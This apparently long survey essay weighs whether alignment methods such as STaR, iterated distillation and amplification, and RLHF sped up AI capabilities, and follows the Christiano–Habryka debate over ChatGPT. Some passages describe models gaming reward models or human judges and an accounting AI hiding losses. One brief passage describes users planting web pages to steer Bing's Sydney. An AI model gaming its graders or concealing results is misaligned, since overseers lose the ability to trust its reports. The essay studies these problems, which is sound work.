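Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, repeatedly trained a model on its own reasoning. They gave a 6-billion-parameter model a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. They then trained the original model on that reasoning and repeated the process with the improved model.

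By itself, this loop stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. To get past this, the researchers showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. For example, if the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the model can work backwards from the answer "grocery cart" to an explanation. The researchers left the hint out of the training data, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

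On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times its size trained to answer directly. In arithmetic, it at first solved under 1% of addition problems with two-digit numbers. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of addition problems with numbers of up to five digits.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed how close their loop is to reinforcement learning. Give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For questions xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, the expected total reward is

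J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The direction in which training should push the model is

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)]

where r̂ᵢ is the reasoning it wrote. Wrong answers contribute zero. What is left is an instruction to make the successful reasoning more likely, which is roughly what training on the successful reasoning does. So the line between distilling good answers and reinforcing them is thin.

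In STaR, people supply only the questions, the answer key and about ten worked examples. Nobody reads the reasoning, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer goes into the training data with the good ones.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, removed the answer key as well. They had a 540-billion-parameter model answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer as correct. In one example, a family orders $90 of food and tips 20%. Two attempts reach a total of $108, while a third calculates the tip on only $80 and gets $96. The researchers kept the attempts that reached $108 and trained the model on them, leaving the reasoning out of some training examples so that the model also practised answering directly.

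Before this training, the model solved 56.5% of a set of school maths problems with one attempt each and 74.4% by a vote among 32 attempts. After training, it solved 82.1% by vote. Across the tests, a single attempt by the new model did about as well as a vote by the old one, or better, so the distillation had worked.

Huang and colleagues' method is closer to IDA than STaR is, because it has no external check on which answers are right. Some readers interested in alignment noticed the resemblance. If a language model roughly simulates a human writer, then asking it to reason and training it on its conclusions resembles asking simulated people to think and training on theirs. One of these readers suggested that sceptics of IDA could now look for failures in real systems. But the method doesn't include H, the human in IDA, and Huang and colleagues ran it only once.

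A vote also can't replace an answer key when right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts and makes the same mistake in 30%. In 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of producing at least one right solution, which an answer key would identify so the model could learn from it. With a vote, the model will usually train on the mistake. Voting can still make a model more reliable at what it can mostly do already.

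Many later methods build on STaR. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists versions that train a separate verifier, write informal thoughts before each step of a formal proof, or learn to ask better questions. It also notes that the theory of why the loop works remains largely unexplored.

The loop also has drawbacks. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, describes it as an "accuracy-first" method that often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Poor calibration makes oversight harder, because a person who directs several copies of a model has to know which answers to doubt. It could also weaken a loop that depends on voting. Huang and colleagues didn't need an answer key because their model's wrong answers usually got fewer votes. If training makes a model equally sure of everything, later rounds will filter out fewer mistakes.

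### DeepSeek-R1 and its small copies

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and explained how the model was trained. In the central method, an experimental version called R1-Zero attempted maths and programming problems many times, simple rules checked the results, and training reinforced the attempts that passed. People often call this reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's final answers or separate steps, because the model might learn to fool the judge.

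For R1 itself, the company alternated two stages of reinforcement learning with two stages of training on worked examples. Many of those examples came from a version of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning. So R1's training has a recognisable amplification step (long reasoning over many attempts, with a check at the end), and it distils the successful reasoning. The finished model still writes out its reasoning, whereas IDA aims to compress the work into an instant answer.

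People chose the problems and wrote the rules, but no one guided the reasoning as H would. DeepSeek's one intervention was to add a reward for reasoning in a single language, after the model had begun to mix languages. This made the reasoning easier for people to read but the model slightly less accurate.

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples to train much smaller models to imitate R1. One with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard maths tests. By one outside estimate, the examples came to less than 0.1% of the text normally used to train a language model from scratch. Finding good reasoning took far more computation than training the smaller models to copy it.

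The small copies are probably the best illustration of the 2018 worry. Anyone can download one, run it on ordinary hardware and use it for any purpose. Some observers concluded that governments could no longer control advanced AI by restricting chips. Others replied that the restrictions still have some effect, because whoever owns the most chips can run more copies for longer.

OpenAI may have used its own reasoning models in much the same way. In early 2025, a commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that the main use of o1, OpenAI's first such model, was to generate training data for the next one. Whenever o1 eventually reached a right answer, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the rest. The commenter compared this to AlphaGo and thought that longer search brings quick gains that soon level off, after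 which developers need a better model to guide the search. The commenter was speculating about a secretive company, and allowed that the method might raise test scores once and then stop helping.

### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up that says it is building general superintelligence, kept the name Iterated Distillation and Amplification for its training method. It describes the method as "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". Its announcement *Cogito v1 Preview* (8 April 2025) introduced five language models trained this way, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters.

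Each round begins with an amplification step, in which the model uses extra computation to reach a better answer. Deep Cogito gives written reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses as examples of amplification techniques. In the distillation step, the company trains the model to internalise the improvement, so the model thinks more effectively in the next round. The company says it does this for every kind of task, including those where no program can check the answer. It also kept the chains of reasoning short, partly because short chains are easier to distil.

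Deep Cogito argues that other methods limit how capable a model can become. A small model trained to copy a large one can't easily surpass it, and a large model trained on material that people have selected is limited by what those people understand. The company expects IDA's limit to depend more on computing power and on how well the loop works.

It reports, as its main evidence, that its models beat the best open models of the same size on most standard tests, and that the largest also beat Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. It says a small team built the models in about 75 days. But the team started with Llama and Qwen models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained at much greater expense, so the 75 days cover only the last part of the work.

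Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed on 31 July with four models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The company trained that model's reasoning as well as its final answers, so that it would stop "meandering". It reports that the model matched the latest version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter, but was somewhat behind the best closed models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 4 Opus. It says all eight model sizes, including more than a thousand training experiments, cost under $3.5 million. The venture capital firm Benchmark led the company's first funding round.

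All these results come from Deep Cogito itself. The company says it removed test questions from its training data by searching for matching text, which would miss reworded questions. It also admits that its models are far better than the Llama models at using software tools mainly because Meta hadn't trained those properly for it.

The comparisons also can't show how much the loop contributed, because they set finished Cogito models against other companies' models, which differ in data and many other details. A better test would be to train the same starting model on the same material with and without the loop, and report the scores after each round. Until someone does that, the results are reasonable evidence that Deep Cogito is good at improving other companies' models, but weak evidence that IDA is the reason.

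### What Deep Cogito left out

Deep Cogito kept Christiano's alternation between amplification and distillation but dropped most of what made his version a safety proposal. The two versions differ most in how they judge answers.

| Loop | How it gets better answers | What the next model learns | What decides which answers are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's IDA | A person delegates to copies of the model | The combined answer | The person's judgement |
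| Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero | Tree search | The search's choice of moves | The rules of the game |
| The 2018 experiments | A hand-written program splits the question | The combined answer | The way the program splits and combines |
| STaR | The model writes out its reasoning, sometimes with a hint | Reasoning that reached the right answer | An answer key |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 attempts and a vote | Reasoning behind the winning answer | The model's own majority |
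| DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning and many attempts | Reasoning that succeeded | Mostly automatic checks |
| Deep Cogito | Extra computation, such as reasoning and checking | The improved answers, and later the reasoning too | The company doesn't say |

In Christiano's scheme, H, the human overseer, is the source of the model's values. Deep Cogito discusses the overseer mainly as a limit on intelligence that the company wants to remove. Its stated costs include human data, so people did contribute, but the announcements don't explain what they did or whether anyone acted as H.

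Christiano also wanted to start with something aligned, or else to design the amplification step to work from any starting point. Deep Cogito started with models trained to predict text, and it gives no evidence about how a round of amplification and distillation affects a model's intentions. Neither announcement mentions corrigibility. Deep Cogito's card for its 14-billion-parameter model repeats the phrase "alignment strategy" and then covers test scores, instructions for use and a licence that allows commercial use, but it has no section on safety tests.

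In its second announcement, Deep Cogito says that developers will need ways to "reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans". That is close to the problem IDA was meant to solve, but the company offers no results on it.

Deep Cogito's goal could also make supervision harder. The company wants a model to guess where its reasoning would have led without writing the reasoning down. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that readable reasoning is good for safety because people can check it, even if it doesn't always accurately show how the model reached its answer. A model with better intuition gives people less reasoning to check. Christiano's design has the same drawback, because the trained model doesn't retain the way H split the question. He was counting on safe distillation to make up for the loss.

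Requiring safe distillation may also greatly slow development. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter called Ofer guessed how long OpenAI would need to build a generally intelligent IDA system if every distillation step had to be safe. Ofer gave a 4% chance that it would take at most one and a half times as long as building an unsafe system, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These were one person's guesses about a narrow version of IDA. If they are roughly right, a developer who skips the safety requirement saves most of the development time, and Christiano's hope for a safe method that could compete with unsafe ones looks unlikely to be met.

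### How much alignment research contributed

Deep Cogito took the name IDA, and the description of it as an alignment strategy, from alignment research. The company may also have gained some of its confidence that the loop could work outside games from Christiano, who had argued for years that it could.

It's less clear that Deep Cogito needed any of this to build its models. The techniques it lists for the amplification step come from research on language models, and in its second announcement the company explains the whole approach by comparing it to AlphaGo. The features the approach shares with IDA are also found in expert iteration. Without Christiano's work, the company could have built much the same models and called the method something else.

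The other cases drew even less on IDA. Anthony and colleagues had published expert iteration before Christiano wrote his comparison, and DeepMind developed the same method separately. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR. Huang and colleagues place their work among older methods in which a model labels its own training data. DeepSeek's method needed little more than a strong language model and problems with checkable answers.

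Christiano's definition also makes it easy to exaggerate his influence. He has called iterated amplification "a very general framework" for any algorithm that alternates between increasing a system's capability and training an efficient copy of the improved system. Another alignment researcher complained that AlphaGo and almost every proposal for supervising AI seemed to count as amplification. By that definition, most reasoning models use something like iterated amplification, whether or not Christiano's work influenced their developers.

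The 2018 objection depends on the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much sooner a capability arrived because of a piece of research. For IDA this was probably small. The strongest public candidate for a speed-up is one start-up whose best model, by its own account, only matched an existing one. IDA could also have had influence that nobody outside the companies can see. Christiano and his co-authors worked at OpenAI in 2018, and their colleagues may have learned something from them that later went into commercial models. But researchers elsewhere had already published the most useful part of the idea.

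The commenter correctly predicted how people would use the loop, but was probably wrong about how much IDA research would speed this up. The same evidence is also a problem for IDA's defenders, because none of these companies has shown that it built the safe version.

### Why companies rely on checkable answers

Wei Dai has offered a different reason why IDA did less for capabilities than people once expected. He suggested that even after training on nearly everything people have written, language models don't reason well enough for developers to amplify them to arbitrary levels, and that companies therefore get most of their gains from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He asked whether this impression was wrong and, if not, what explained it. The problem might be specific to language models, or human reasoning might also be deficient, in which case even a vast hierarchy of people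 consulting one another would stop making progress. Or perhaps no reasoner can reach unlimited capability just by thinking for longer.

One respondent blamed a fixable fault in language models but thought a hierarchy of people would also hit the last of these limits. Reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and observing the world often takes far less effort than working out what it must be like. A million careful thinkers couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead from today's measurements, because tiny measurement errors would grow until they made the forecast useless. If this is right, Cotra's condition that repeated amplification can reach arbitrarily high capability fails for many practical problems, however good the overseer is.

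The same reply rejected the sharp contrast between the two methods. Much of reinforcement learning on checkable answers consists of a model working something out slowly and then learning to do it faster. The mathematics of STaR supports this. Another participant couldn't see how much the methods' results would differ, since both make successful text more likely, and asked for a concrete description of how to run iterated amplification on a language model.

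Another participant pointed out that a model needs good hunches about where to look for this to work, because the space of possible solutions is enormous. The internet has enough worked mathematics and programming for a model to learn hunches at roughly human level, and training can then improve them somewhat. This participant expected the approach to have limits.

Dai's suggestion fits the experiments fairly well. A loop with an outside check can learn from rare successes. Without one, it has to rely on its own majority answer, and in the addition experiments described earlier, errors eventually piled up. But these experiments lacked reliable error correction, and Christiano's scheme includes a person, H, who could provide some. Developers have mostly left H out because automatic checks are cheaper, so there is little evidence of how far a model could improve with a careful H.

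The two methods also differ in which questions they cover. A program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a transport plan treats poorer districts fairly, which is the kind of question Christiano designed IDA for. Companies that rely on checkable answers should therefore expect faster progress in mathematics than in moral judgement, the gap that worried Dai in 2018. Deep Cogito says its loop already works on questions that no program can check. If other groups reproduced that result, it would count against Dai's explanation and make the missing safety tests much more important.

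## Learning from human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. No program can check whether a summary keeps the important points or a letter of apology sounds sincere, but a person can usually say which of two attempts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a model. Christiano and other safety researchers began scaling it up to modern AI systems in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. This makes RLHF harder to justify than IDA, which had little visible effect on commercial AI, for those who defend alignment research that also makes AI more capable.

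### Turning choices into a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a score. A contractor watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the system to behave in ways the reward model scored highly, which produced new behaviour for the contractor to compare.

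The same procedure works for text. Suppose a language model writes two answers to a question, and the reward model scores them r₁ and r₂. The predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. The training penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the first answer and 1.31 if they choose the second, so a wrong prediction changes the network more than a right one.

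The reward model saves a great deal of human time. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of play, more than people could watch, and the contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of that play. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and 700 comparisons were enough for most of the robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it is not obvious how to write a formula that rewards one.

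The weakness is that training rewards predicted approval, which a system can sometimes get without doing the job well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train language models to summarise articles. The models mostly copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings. The judges liked the summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that the judges used simple rules of thumb and that the models had learned to exploit this.

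### Groundwork for amplification

It is hard to write a good reward function even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to the fear that powerful AI would pursue the wrong objectives, and presented learning from people's choices as a step towards telling AI what people really want.

Christiano also needed RLHF for his other plans. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. IDA depends on such judgements, so few people cared about its deeper problems. He hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first version of amplification by the end of that year. Both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

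Learning from people's ratings wasn't a new idea in 2017. The 2017 researchers cite a long line of earlier work and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. The systems in those papers had at most four independent ways to move, while some of the simulated robots in the 2017 work had dozens. Given this history, somebody would probably have used the idea on language models eventually, but it's unclear when.

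At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving built up the team that produced the 2019 results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) refined the method until, in Christiano's view, it seemed ready for commercial use. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

### A small model that people preferred

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, to make InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. Given a prompt in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

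The training had three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model from step 1 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

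In the last step, the model also pays a penalty for moving too far from where it started. For a request x and an answer y, the reward is

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after step 1, and β sets how much the change matters. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times more likely, the penalty is about 0.23. This makes it less worthwhile for the model to drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

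The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given worked examples. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

RLHF made existing abilities much easier to use but added little to capabilities directly. GPT-3 could already do many of these tasks with careful prompting, and the small model had no more knowledge than the large one. At first, RLHF even lowered scores on some standard tests, a drop that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into RLHF.

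Any large effect on capabilities would therefore have to come from money and attention, and the results gave companies a good reason to provide both. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models.

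### What InstructGPT gave to safety

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on some measures. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the request, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often.

Other results fit the complaint that such methods can serve any purpose. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when asked to be toxic it was much more so. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and they call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. They could have used the same method to teach the model to refuse, and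 planned to try this later.

Ouyang and colleagues also openly described whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the requests. The researchers don't claim that any of these people are the right source of values. As with IDA, the operators have to choose whose values to use, though here it is easier to see who made that choice.

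### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his essay in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until somebody has built the simple solution. If nobody has used RLHF, it is difficult to interest people in a speculative flaw in it or to find out whether the flaw is real. Several of the more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same components. Building them gives safety researchers engineering experience that they will need even if the eventual solution is quite different.

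He gives several reasons for thinking that the harm was small. Companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered to their profits. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field. So the capability gains they produce by accident should normally be a small share of the total, although a particular case could be an exception.

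Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

He also doubts that making AI less useful is a sensible way to slow it down. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. If useful products arrive late, people will underestimate AI for longer, and investment may then rise more suddenly. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he would rather AI reach that point gradually than in a late rush.

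He is defending particular research, and rejects any general link between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. Researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses, and a project that only makes a chatbot more pleasant would probably not qualify. He favours work that helps people judge answers they can't easily check, prevents rare but disastrous mistakes, or studies cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

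Other critics worry that RLHF hides problems by training models to look good. Christiano accepts that a model trained for high ratings may find bad ways to get them, but he thinks this makes RLHF useful for producing realistic examples of the problem. Researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. He also doubts that obvious faults would push companies towards deeper solutions, because the companies would probably find another quick fix.

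### Whether an early start can help only one side

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, it isn't clear that safety researchers gained anything by developing it first. One commenter on the essay argued that the work either changed nothing, because others would have done it, or did harm by advancing capabilities.

Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. His team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and he thinks companies would have picked it up once it was. For example, if safety researchers had a working method in 2019 and companies would otherwise have developed one in early 2023, research that builds on RLHF would start about four years earlier, but a chatbot released in late 2022 would arrive only a few months earlier than it otherwise would have. This answers the dilemma if companies would have caught up that quickly and if researchers used the extra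 years well.

The researchers used their head start less well than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and methods that split up problems to start working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude, so much of the head start went to research that the models couldn't yet support. He calls this the most compelling argument against RLHF having had much impact. The researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited smaller models.

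### Habryka's ten billion dollars

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by January, that OpenAI and Microsoft had made a $10 billion deal, and that Google was rushing to release a rival.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that he was "very confused" to read, just after this success, that RLHF had little commercial importance. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. He was thinking mainly of spending inside Google and across the rest of the industry, and the figure matches the Microsoft deal only by coincidence.

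Christiano at first found the number unreasonable, because if OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and each successful model all got credit on this scale, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. But when causes overlap, their contributions can add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders, each was responsible for the whole company, and their contributions add up to twice its value. Christiano later pointed out that the effects of independent causes don't simply add up either. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because the squares of the effects add (100 × 10² = 100²).

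To justify the figure, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that investment varies by about half from year to year. If products such as ChatGPT account for half of that variation, they are responsible for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion is 8% to 20% of this, which seemed fair to him for the most successful AI product so far. He also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when the figure of 100 million users came out.

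Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was probably willing to accept the $10 billion figure. That is 2–5% of the total, and he guessed that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

A simple calculation gives numbers similar to his, though he didn't set one out. If investment multiplies by g every year, a lasting increase of a fraction x is equivalent to reaching each level of investment log(1 + x) / log g years earlier. If investment doubles every year, a 2% increase brings each level forward by about one and a half weeks, and a 5% increase by nearly four. The real effect on progress should be smaller, because money can't immediately buy experienced researchers. Slower growth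 in investment would make the effect larger.

Habryka thought that Christiano was undercounting, because much of the new money would go directly into building general AI. He had long guessed, more or less at random, that a dollar spent on applying AI speeds up powerful AI by only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at it. He therefore multiplied the effect by three to five, which turns one or two weeks into three to ten weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and his final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

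By this point, the competing estimates of ChatGPT's effect were roughly one month and roughly three months. Habryka believed RLHF accounted for at least half of that effect. If so, his estimate implies that RLHF contributed at least four to eight weeks, without allowing for others doing the same thing soon afterwards. Christiano thought RLHF accounted for much less.

All these numbers are guesses, and the investment total may be the least certain. One commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion in 2023, a third of it on salaries of $300,000, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. The commenter thought a combined $50 billion was more likely. If the total were that small, $10 billion would be a fifth of it, worth about 14 weeks under the doubling assumption. But Habryka's $10 billion might then be too high as well.

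Habryka was even more worried about how many companies would join in. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and he expected regulation to be harder once both were committed. Another commenter thought the two companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, and that sudden visible progress could make the public take the dangers seriously. An estimate in weeks leaves out effects like these, which could easily be more important.

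### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Christiano thinks ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free, anyone could talk to it, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thinks a version trained only to imitate good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. Jan Leike, who had taken over the RLHF team, said that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. But he said it was better aligned with what people wanted, and he thought users were responding to that too.

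OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Those methods begin with supervised training, so the product's success alone can't show which part of the training mattered.

InstructGPT provides a cleaner comparison. About 73% of the time, the contractors preferred the full version to one trained only to imitate their answers. Two other versions of GPT-3, trained on large public collections of tasks with instructions, did worse still. So reinforcement learning clearly improved the answers, and supervised training depended heavily on having good examples. But a slightly worse chatbot might also have attracted many users.

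Christiano pointed to two models that developers could use before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. He considered text-davinci-003 a real but modest improvement. A commenter who used these models most days agreed that the larger jump had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had been unimpressed by conversations with text-davinci-002 but noticed that ChatGPT was much better the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the models.

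People chose the answers that text-davinci-002 learned from, so it isn't really an example of doing without human feedback. Participants disagreed about whether to call this reinforcement learning, a distinction that was also hard to draw for STaR. Christiano's case is fairly strong if the claim is only that OpenAI could have skipped the reinforcement learning step, but weaker if the alternative is a chatbot built with no human ratings at all.

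Habryka placed more weight on control. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners, and he thought RLHF was much better at stopping a model from saying controversial things. Another commenter similarly guessed that models trained in the two ways differ only modestly in the quality of their good answers but more in how often they give bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care mostly about the bad answers, in which case average ratings would understate RLHF's value.

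### Bing as disputed evidence

Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users called it Sydney, and it soon became known for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka treated the chatbot as a natural experiment in replacing RLHF with the next best method, and concluded that a company needed RLHF to make a product it could sell.

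Others in the discussion doubted this. Sydney could search the web, and some users put up pages for it to find in order to steer its replies, which made it easier to abuse than ChatGPT. It also repeated itself a lot. Text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, an early-2022 chatbot from Google, didn't do this, although neither was trained with full RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

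Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF, since it is one product and the claim about its training is a guess. But if Habryka was right about the training, the episode also supports Christiano's argument. A company whose chatbot insults its customers has a strong reason to look for a better method, and by then one would have been easy to find.

### Getting lost in the crowd

Habryka's best evidence that others would have been slow is their record up to then. RLHF had been public since 2017, yet by his account the only laboratory other than OpenAI with its own system for it was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

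Christiano answered that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and would obviously have done RLHF or something just as good. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if somebody had warned him that RLHF would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Charlie Steiner, who had earlier questioned the comparison between IDA and AlphaGo Zero, disputed Christiano's more general argument that safety researchers are too few to add much to AI capabilities. There may be 300,000 people working on AI and only 300 working on alignment, but Steiner thought the 300,000 were the wrong group to compare against.

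His example is robustness, or making models cope with unusual inputs. One of the main machine-learning conferences had only about 50 papers on it in 2022, so one good paper is about 2% of that year's work. Most of the others are about today's products, such as ways to stop a particular attack on a language model. An alignment researcher who takes very powerful AI seriously will choose the kind of robustness that such a system needs, which few others are working on. Steiner guessed that the effective size of the field is about ten, which would raise the paper's share to 10%.

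Steiner saw RLHF as an example of the same pattern, since Christiano worked on it for alignment before people seeking profit did. Thinking far ahead gives alignment researchers an advantage, and it also means they sometimes find useful capabilities first.

The figure of ten is a rough guess about a different subject, but Steiner is surely right that the relevant comparison is with people who would have done similar work. For RLHF, that group grew quickly, from a tiny number in 2017 to every large AI company after ChatGPT. The speed-up from safety researchers' work depends on how soon others would have started without it. Christiano thinks they would have started as soon as language models were good enough to sell. The slow start elsewhere suggests a delay of perhaps a year or so, but some of that may only reflect how weak the models were.

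Steiner was less alarmed by RLHF itself than this might suggest. He worried more about research that unlocks an entirely new ability than about research that makes existing products 5% better. He also noted that people mostly want RLHF to get complicated human preferences into an AI, which is what Christiano designed it to do.

### Preference training after ChatGPT

A simpler alternative, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), appeared within months. It trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the reported experiments, it matched or beat standard RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions, and was much easier to run. This supports Christiano's belief that other methods could have replaced the reinforcement step. But the new method still needs people to say which answer they prefer, and it came after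 RLHF had shown how useful those preferences were.

By 2025, some of the most important training kept reinforcement learning but dropped the human preferences. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for R1-Zero because of the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues had suspected in their summaries. If Wei Dai is right that companies now get most of their gains from training on checkable answers, RLHF has become less important for raising capabilities than it seemed in early 2023. RLHF, or something like it, is still an obvious choice for teaching tone, helpfulness and when to refuse, which no program can check.

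RLHF may also have contributed to these later gains in a way the investment estimates leave out. Christiano recalls that the 2019 project required OpenAI to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models. Some of the experience from running reinforcement learning on them may have carried over to reasoning models such as o1. DeepSeek's success shows that other companies could learn to do this too, but OpenAI did it first.

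## Oversight methods that also raise accuracy

RLHF works only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and nobody can reliably judge a million lines of complicated code. If a future system does work that people can't check, training it on human approval will reward whatever looks right to the people judging it.

Safety researchers mostly test proposed oversight methods on tasks where they already know the right answers. This makes progress easy to measure, but they usually measure accuracy, which companies also want. Process supervision, debate, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels all improved accuracy in such tests.

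### Grading each step

Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Process supervision is meant to make models safer by stopping them from getting good results in bad ways. Suppose an AI that keeps a company's accounts can raise the reported profit by hiding a loss. Rewarding the AI for reported profit encourages this, but a person who grades each step has a chance to object.

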